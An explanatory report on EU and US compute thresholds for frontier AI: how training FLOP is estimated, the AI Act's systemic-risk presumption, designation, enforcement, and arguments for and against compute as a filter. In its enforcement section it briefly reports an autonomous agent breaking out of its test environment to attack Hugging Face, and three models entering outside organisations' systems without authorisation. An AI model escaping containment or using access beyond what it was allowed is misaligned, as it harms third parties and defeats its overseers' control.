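# Regulating Frontier AI Models by Size and Capability: Compute Thresholds and Their Alternatives

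## Training compute and the EU's systemic-risk category

A compute threshold is a legal rule that imposes duties on an AI model's developer once the computation used to train the model exceeds a stated amount. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is classed as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer can show that it does not belong in that category. American statutes set the threshold ten times higher and add a test of the company's size. Both sets of legislators wanted heavier duties for the few developers of the most advanced models and lighter ones, or none, for everybody else.

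Counting the arithmetic operations used in training is an odd way to identify dangerous models, and people who agree that the most advanced models need special rules disagree about using it. Some would keep the count as a first filter. Others think it is too crude to keep, or would supplement or replace it with measures of a model's performance in capability tests, its number of users, or its developer's financial resources. The debate relies on a few technical terms and a few articles of European law.

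Most of the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, without reference to compute. It sorts them largely by use, so software for hiring or law enforcement can carry heavy duties while most other software carries none. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The developer of a large language model cannot list everything that customers will build with it, so sorting by use does not work well for models. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. The systemic-risk category is the upper tier of that chapter.

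### What training compute counts

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's "size" usually means its number of parameters. The parameters start out random. During training, a program feeds the model stretches of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The trained model predicts text well and can also answer questions, translate and write software.

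Nearly all of that work consists of additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is an amount, not a speed, though chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute:

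C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. To learn from the error, the computer works backwards through the network. This takes about twice as many operations, four, because at each parameter it calculates both how the error depends on the incoming value and how it depends on the parameter.

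The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating distant words in a long text to one another. It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters used per token, not the total.

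Llama 3.1 405B, a model that the American company Meta released for free download in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would need about 69 days to do that much computation. A smaller model in the same family, with 70 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, requires about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

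Models trained with the same amount of compute can have different numbers of parameters. For example, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. A law based on training compute therefore doesn't strictly regulate models by size, though people often describe it that way.

The estimate also covers only the main training run. Article 51 of the Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation used for other work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning it or generating artificial training text. A model that the simple formula places just below the threshold may therefore exceed it under the Act.

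### From compute to capability to risk

The law uses training compute as a measurable proxy for risk, which regulators cannot measure directly, much as it uses a minimum driving age as a proxy for a driver's judgement. The reasoning is that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm or help somebody else do it.

The inference from training compute to capability relies on a pattern that AI researchers described around 2020. When a developer increases parameters and data together, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a curve smooth enough for the developer to forecast the result of a large training run from a series of small ones. Low prediction error does not by itself show that a model can do any particular task. But over several generations of models, broader abilities such as coding and mathematics improved as the error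 fell, and a company that multiplied its training budget by ten could reasonably expect a better model.

The link between capability and risk is less clear. In an early set of answers on the Act, the European Commission described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harms that providers must address, including attacks on computer systems, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and accidents or attacks involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material. Capability clearly affects several of these risks. For example, a model that cannot write working code is of little use to someone breaking into a hospital's network.

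Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risk rises with a model's capabilities and reach, and misuse, reliability, security and autonomy also affect it. Training compute is at best a proxy for capabilities. It does not measure reach, because a model's FLOP count stays the same however many users it has.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, so a compute threshold will misclassify models in both directions. It will miss a model that performs very well on modest compute because its developer used better data or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and it will catch a mediocre model trained with a lot of compute. The AI Act provides a way to correct each error. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk category, and a provider can argue that its model should be excluded despite exceeding the threshold.

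### Getting into the category

Only a general-purpose model can fall into the systemic-risk category. The Act defines "general-purpose" in words, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a compute figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission links the figure to the typical cost of training a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula above, a model of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP with a dataset of about 17 trillion tokens.

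This lower line is only indicative. A model above it may fall outside the chapter if it lacks real generality, and a model below it may fall inside if it can competently do many different things. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not binding law, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Some technical work supports the guidelines. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts who worked on how to categorise models (European Commission, 2025). One of the six resulting reports deals with training compute thresholds.

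The compute threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and has a firmer legal basis, but Article 51 begins with capability. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, under which a general-purpose model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and ...". Those tools include benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model.

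Under the second paragraph of Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". The Commission therefore does not have to test the model before the duties apply, and it is up to the provider to show that the model is an exception. A model below the threshold can still qualify. On the article's wording, a model that matches the best in the world after training with 8 × 10^24 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the systemic-risk category.

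Article 51's legal test of capability works in practice as a test of compute. The article specifies no benchmark or passing score, so it gives a company just below the 10^25 threshold no test to run to learn where it stands. The Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators and can also change the compute threshold. In its own FAQ, the Commission calls this whole capability route the "compute threshold condition".

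The other way in is designation, a decision by the Commission that a particular model belongs in the category. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of sixty independent experts that advises it on enforcement. Compute need not have reached 10^25. What the Commission has to find is that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII to the Act tells it what to look at. In Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of that part of the law, the list starts with plain measures of scale. The full set of criteria is:

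- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- (c) training compute, in FLOP or by way of estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of what it can do, including how readily it takes on new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
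- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

Three of the criteria measure scale, but others cover tested ability and reach, which the 10^25 threshold does not measure. The Act does not weight the criteria. The recital on designation, reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an overall assessment, and the European Commission has added that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. On that view, a model that browses the web and runs programs on its own could enter the category even if its training compute would otherwise attract no notice.

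Because of this flexibility, providers cannot predict whether the Commission will designate them. More detailed criteria would help, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had moved the rules on designation criteria down its list of work for the year.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider whose model meets the capability test, in practice by passing 10^25 FLOP, must notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets a deadline of two weeks from when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point matters more, because a developer decides the number of parameters, the amount of data and the chips it will need before a large training run begins. On the simple estimate, Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed 10^25 FLOP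 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its training, but Meta could have predicted this before training began. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, another law firm's copy of the preamble, gives this upfront allocation of computing resources as the reason notification is especially relevant to the FLOP threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it exists, which a test of the finished model would not allow.

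The presumption is rebuttable, since the provider may argue along with its notification that the model should stay out of the category. The wording of Article 52 is discouraging, as the provider must bring "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's FAQ, a provider can argue either that the model does not match the most advanced ones, regardless of its training compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and ended up with test scores far behind the leaders could naturally make the first argument.

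Contesting a model's systemic-risk classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that waited for the decision before complying would already be in breach. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. It is therefore sensible for a provider with a doubtful case to comply while contesting the classification.

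If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model that presents systemic risks, the Commission may designate the model as having systemic risk once it learns of it. A provider whose model is designated under the Annex XIII criteria may request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and it must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

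Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. No such list seems to exist yet. The Commission's text of the article and its FAQ do not link to one, and its statement on the start of enforcement in August 2026 describes the duties on the most advanced models without naming any. None of these pages mentions a formal designation either. Designation through an expert alert is unlikely to have been in use for long, since the scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, according to the same statement.

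Although the list is missing, a model above 10^25 FLOP still belongs to the category by law, and its provider has the same duties as if the Commission had published the model's name. But outsiders cannot see which models the Commission counts, whether any provider has tried a rebuttal, or how the Commission answered, so they have to judge how well the threshold sorts models without that information.

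### What the category adds

Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these requirements.

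The open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, and Article 55 adds four duties for their providers. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

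The second of these duties also applies before a model's release. According to the FAQ, the risks a provider must assess include those from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to assess risks before release became a practical matter in the summer of 2026.

None of the four duties has a numerical standard. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out specific measures for each duty, or by using other means and explaining to the Commission why those are adequate. The 10^25 threshold therefore determines which providers have these duties, but not how much risk is too much. Companies above it must carry out tests, write reports and do security work, but they do not face a ban or need a licence.

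Misclassifying a model by its FLOP count therefore has moderate consequences. If the threshold catches a mediocre model by mistake, the provider spends some months on evaluation and documentation. The provider of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold must still meet the basic transparency duties, but does not have to test whether the model can help with weapons or report its accidents to the AI Office unless the Commission intervenes. A separate rule covers companies that modify somebody else's model.

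### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the EU market from that date on. Older models, which would include Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the Commission offered cooperation and promised to treat companies that had signed the Code of Practice but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026.

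According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission's main powers are to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability and fine a provider for refusing an information request.

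The Commission has presented this as a smaller change than it sounds. Its AI Office had already been holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers for a year, and it described them as its first tool of choice, which would continue and, if anything, intensify after August. It has also opened channels for the public, employees of AI companies and businesses that build on their models to report breaches.

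Safety incidents pushed the Commission towards its formal powers almost at once. In mid-July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that, also during tests, three of its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations without authorisation. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had asked more than thirty companies for information on the safety and security of their models and on copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not themselves allege a breach.

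The Commission at first withheld the recipients' names. In October its vice-president for digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A few days later, Euronews ran the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern the Article 55 duties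 and focus on what the models did. Training compute is relevant to them only because it would bring those duties into force.

That fact comes from the providers. In the same newsletter, Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, compute use and evaluation results. The objection has merit for compute. An outsider can run the 6ND estimate for Llama 3.1 because Meta published both numbers, but many developers keep theirs private. The Commission is better placed than an outsider because it can demand technical documentation that covers computational resources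 and energy consumption, although the provider also writes that documentation.

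## The case for training compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds agree that training compute is a poor measure of danger. They argue that a regulator must first choose which models to examine closely, and that it needs a way of choosing that costs little and works before a model reaches the market.

Heim and Koessler set out this argument in the most detail in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They were partly replying to Hooker, who doubts in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a usable proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler concede much of the criticism but conclude that compute is still the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny, because it has six properties that no other metric combines.

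### The six properties

Training compute correlates with risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy", since each of these relationships is imprecise. A model's abilities can jump while its error falls smoothly, and the harm it does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each relationship had a correlation of 0.8 and that the noise in each was unrelated to the noise in the others. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. High compute would make a model a better candidate for inspection than one picked at random, but would not show that it was dangerous.

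Compute is also easy to count. A developer can estimate it from the model's design, as in the 6ND estimate, or from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. The industry has no standard method, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre co-written by Heim, found that hardware-based and design-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference matters only near the threshold, where one method might give 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.1 × 10^25.

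Defenders of compute thresholds have changed their minds about which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first large training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all compute that directly updates the released model's parameters. They acknowledged that the link between the first run's compute and the model's capability had weakened.

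Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator can require precautions during training. The obvious one is security, because a thief can copy a model's parameters long before its release. Capability tests come too late to trigger such precautions, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of capability too unreliable to replace them.

Outsiders can in principle check how much compute a developer used to train a model. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, bill by the chip-hour and could confirm a customer's total without seeing the model's design or training data. Such checks are mostly hypothetical for now. Erben and colleagues note that regulators may need new laws or the companies' cooperation to obtain the records, and that the AI Act does not clearly give them that authority.

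A compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A benchmark threshold is easier to evade, since a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test with little loss of real ability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but a regulator looking for dangerous models could still miss one that falls below the threshold.

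Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler put the price of the chips for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a low rental rate and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. Few organisations can spend the larger sum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the companies capable of frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on industry low. But Heim and Koessler also report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $7 million run would cost about $700,000 seven years later, and a fixed threshold would cover much smaller firms.

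### How the rival metrics compare

Heim and Koessler graded eleven metrics against these properties. One of them, "effective compute", adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. If a new model matches the performance of an older method that would have needed four times as much computation, it has four times the effective compute. The grades are first-pass judgements by the two authors, not measurements. Six of the metrics compare as follows:

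| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
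| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Training compute scores only moderately on correlation with risk, and it leads the other metrics because it does better on practical criteria. The number of parameters comes close, but a mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase it without making the model more capable. The number of users is easy to count after a model's release but doesn't reflect the risk that someone steals the model before then. Risk estimates address the regulator's concern most directly, but they rely on expert judgement because AI has so little accident history. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to base it on.

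The case for preferring compute to tests or user numbers therefore depends on how much a regulator values early warning. A regulator content to examine models some months after release would have less reason to prefer compute.

### What the filter should not decide

Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Under their proposal, crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

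If two models are each trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, both developers have to notify the regulator and test their models. If evaluators find that one model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen and the other gives none, only the first model's developer has to restrict it on this ground. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as strong security during training, provided the developer can relax them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

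Other laws also use simple measures as a first filter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although a large audience does not prove that a platform harms anyone. Heim and Koessler would keep compute out of most AI regulation. Whether hiring software discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

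They read the EU presumption as mostly following this scheme, since it leads to notification and evaluation and the provider can contest it. The duty to reduce systemic risks goes further, and they wanted the Code of Practice to tie specific safeguards to test results.

More sceptical writers also accept compute as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several defects of compute thresholds and opposes using them alone, but concludes that they may work best as a cheap initial screen if legislators use them at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) also calls them a useful pre-screen, but objects that they do not govern what happens after training.

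### Updating the filter, and compute as evidence in court

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) defend the same kind of filter, on the condition that any law containing a threshold also provides a way to change it. Heim is again a co-author, along with the legal scholar Christoph Winter. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and evidence that models at a given level are safe as a reason to raise it.

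Updating a threshold can be slow because American agencies normally propose a rule and collect comments before putting it into force. Congress could instead authorise an agency to apply a new threshold at once and take comments afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends periodic reviews and suggests a safety margin, because post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If a regulator is worried about the abilities of a typical model trained with 10^26 operations, and expects post-training to improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, it would set the threshold at 10^25.

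Compute could matter in law even without a threshold. In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could consider training compute on both points. A developer that spends ten times as much on a model because it expects greater capability will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the model's misuse or theft. If a company advertises that it follows a safety policy with stricter protection for more capable models, compute could also help a court decide whether the advertising was misleading.

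More speculatively, they suggest that the US Food and Drug Administration could treat a large change in training compute as one sign that the software in a medical device needs a new review. Agencies could also use compute to estimate how many developers a proposed rule would affect. These uses are less risky than a fixed threshold because a court or agency can weigh compute alongside other evidence. They may also be less useful, since in a lawsuit over a cyberattack, for example, the developer's own test results would usually be better evidence of what it could have foreseen than the model's FLOP count.

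### What each kind of error costs

A false negative, which leaves a dangerous model unexamined, is usually far worse than a false positive, which leads to a needless evaluation. Whether this justifies testing every model depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses and how much a test costs.

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, ten of them dangerous. Twenty models exceed the compute threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones. A thorough evaluation costs $2 million and has an 80 percent chance of detecting a dangerous model, which the developer then fixes. Each undetected dangerous model causes an expected loss of $500 million.

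Testing all 1,000 models costs $2 billion. The tests miss two of the ten dangerous models on average, for an expected loss of $1 billion and a total of $3 billion. Testing only the twenty models above the threshold costs $40 million. These tests miss on average 1.8 of the nine dangerous models above the threshold, and the tenth is below it and goes untested. The expected loss from these 2.8 models is $1.4 billion, for a total of $1.44 billion. The filter adds $400 million in expected losses but saves $1.96 billion on testing.

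The general condition is short. Leaving the models below the threshold untested is the cheaper policy when

c > q × s × L

where c is the cost of a test, q is the share of untested models that are dangerous, s is the chance that a test detects a dangerous model, and L is the expected loss from one that goes undetected. Here q is 1 in 980, so the right-hand side is about $408,000, well below the $2 million price of a test. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

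| Assumption | Filter, then test | Test every model |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.44 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Six of the ten dangerous models fall below the threshold | $3.44 billion | $3.00 billion |
| An undetected dangerous model costs $5 billion | $14.04 billion | $12.00 billion |
| An equally good test costs $50,000 | $1.40 billion | $1.05 billion |

Filtering also reduces the number of false alarms. If an evaluation wrongly labels 5 percent of harmless models as dangerous, testing every model produces about 50 false alarms and eight correct ones. Testing only the twenty models above the threshold produces, on average, fewer than one false alarm and about seven correct ones.

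The hardest number to obtain is q. A regulator that tests only models above the threshold gathers no evidence about those below it, so it cannot tell from its own records whether the filter is failing. To find out, it would have to test some smaller models as well or rely on outside warnings, such as alerts from the EU's scientific panel. The totals also combine losses that fall on different people. Developers bear most of the cost of a needless evaluation, while much of the loss from a missed model would fall on people who had no part in building it.

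### The start-up argument

Testing every new AI model would be hardest on companies with little money. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill with a 10^26 threshold. He had asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. Soon after the veto, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that measuring those risks directly would require expensive evaluations of every new model. It said that OpenAI and Google could afford them but many start-ups could not, so a rule meant to be more precise would entrench the largest companies.

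A regulator could use a filter other than compute, but this argument assumes that the only alternative is no filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, defines frontier AI as models whose performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Under such a rule, a start-up with a weaker model would have to run some standard tests but not the expensive evaluations for dangerous capabilities. A law could also exempt small companies directly.

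Transformer considers user numbers, demonstrated impact and money spent on the model, but rejects them because they track performance less closely than compute does and many can be measured only after release. The objection is weak for spending, since the article itself relies on a close correlation between compute and cost. A dollar threshold would spare many of the same start-ups, and a developer knows its training budget in advance.

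The price of an evaluation also matters, and Transformer doesn't give one. Universal testing would indeed shut out many small developers if it cost $2 million per model, but at $50,000 the burden would be modest for a company that had already paid millions for training.

Transformer also assumes that the threshold will rise over time, so that only a handful of the largest developers remain above it. The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since the current figure covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The start-up argument therefore supports a high, rising threshold better than the EU's present one. But a rising threshold eventually exempts models as capable as those it once covered. Transformer sets that problem aside and defends the filter only as a way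 to notice dangerous capabilities when they first appear.

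## The case that size is a poor guide to risk

A compute filter is useful only if dangerous models tend to be above the threshold. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, challenged that assumption in July 2024 in the first long critique of compute thresholds. She criticized the EU's 10^25 presumption and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws have since used the same figure.

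Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, at the time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a shorter version of her argument for policymakers. The company had a commercial interest in the question, but it did not clearly favour either side. A high compute threshold tends to spare developers of smaller models. But Cohere also builds multilingual models, which need more compute for each added language, and Hooker objects that thresholds may penalise them.

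### Hooker's argument

Hooker begins with small models that outperform larger ones. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 27B and Command R 35B all outperform Falcon 180B. The number in each name gives the model's parameters in billions. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5 percent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose in two years from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, new designs and better post-training, which add little or nothing to training compute. Some of the rise may be illusory, since developers can tune a model to a leaderboard's tests.

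She also doubts that anyone can say in advance which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have proved reliable only for forecasting how well a model predicts text. On actual tasks, code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit these curves to fewer than 100 models, and a legislator who sets a threshold for years ahead has to extrapolate well beyond that data. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that researchers can test the claim that error falls as compute grows, but not the claim that new abilities then emerge, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when.

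When Hooker wrote, no deployed model exceeded the American threshold and only a handful exceeded the European one. She concluded that both governments were concentrating on hypothetical future dangers and neglecting the harms of models already in use. Her counts soon became outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

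Hooker's other complaint was that neither government had justified its number. The Commission did say, in a passage Cohere quotes, that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not yet well enough understood". That is a reason to examine the most advanced models, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than, say, 3 × 10^24.

### Parameters are a worse measure than compute

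Hooker's examples compare models by their number of parameters, so they are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem. Small recent models often train on far more text than large older ones. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute.

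BLOOM is a more extreme case. Its developers trained it on roughly 366 billion tokens, which took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule based on parameters would wrongly rank BLOOM far above Llama 3 8B, which took more compute to train.

Mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of a model's sub-networks (the experts), make parameter counts even less informative. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Its predecessor has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The table compares them with two dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It assumes 20 trillion training tokens for each model, so the results are illustrations, not estimates of the compute the developers actually used.

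| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Compute for 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hypothetical dense model | 1.05 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The first and last models have the same number of parameters, but the dense model needs twenty times as much compute. The dense model would exceed even the American threshold, while Mistral Large 4 would stay below the European threshold unless its developer trained it on more than about 32 trillion tokens.

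Hooker asked whether a regulator should count the compute for every expert or only for those active when the model produces an answer, and recommended counting every expert. For experts trained together, the formula already does this. Each token adds the operations of the experts that process it, so the total includes every expert's training. Counting is harder when a developer trains several models separately and then combines them, because counting only the final model could leave out most of the computation.

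The rules for counting compute have improved since 2024, at least in the EU. The Commission's guidelines require providers to document how they estimate compute and to keep the error within 30 percent, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Hooker raised other problems that are harder to settle with a formula. Developers can do part of the computation with integers or less precise decimals. The American order counted integer operations the same as floating-point ones, although lower precision can reduce performance. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, which Hooker saw as a loophole. She also objected that a FLOP count applies to one model, while many products pass a request through several models and give them access to search engines or other tools.

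### Compute and capability

A filter can work even if many small models outperform larger ones. Falcon and BLOOM were below 10^25 FLOP by the estimates above, so the EU filter would not have covered them or the smaller models that outperformed them. Even if a mediocre model crossed the threshold, the downside would be an unnecessary evaluation.

The filter fails more seriously if a model below the threshold matches the best models above it. DeepSeek's R1, which *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) cites against compute thresholds, is therefore a more relevant example than Falcon. The Chinese model performed comparably to models from leading American developers with much less training compute. A regulator can designate such models one by one if they are rare, but the filter will select the wrong group if reasoning training, distillation and more efficient methods make them common.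 This narrower version of the objection that compute doesn't predict capability still holds, and its strength depends on how models have developed since Hooker wrote.

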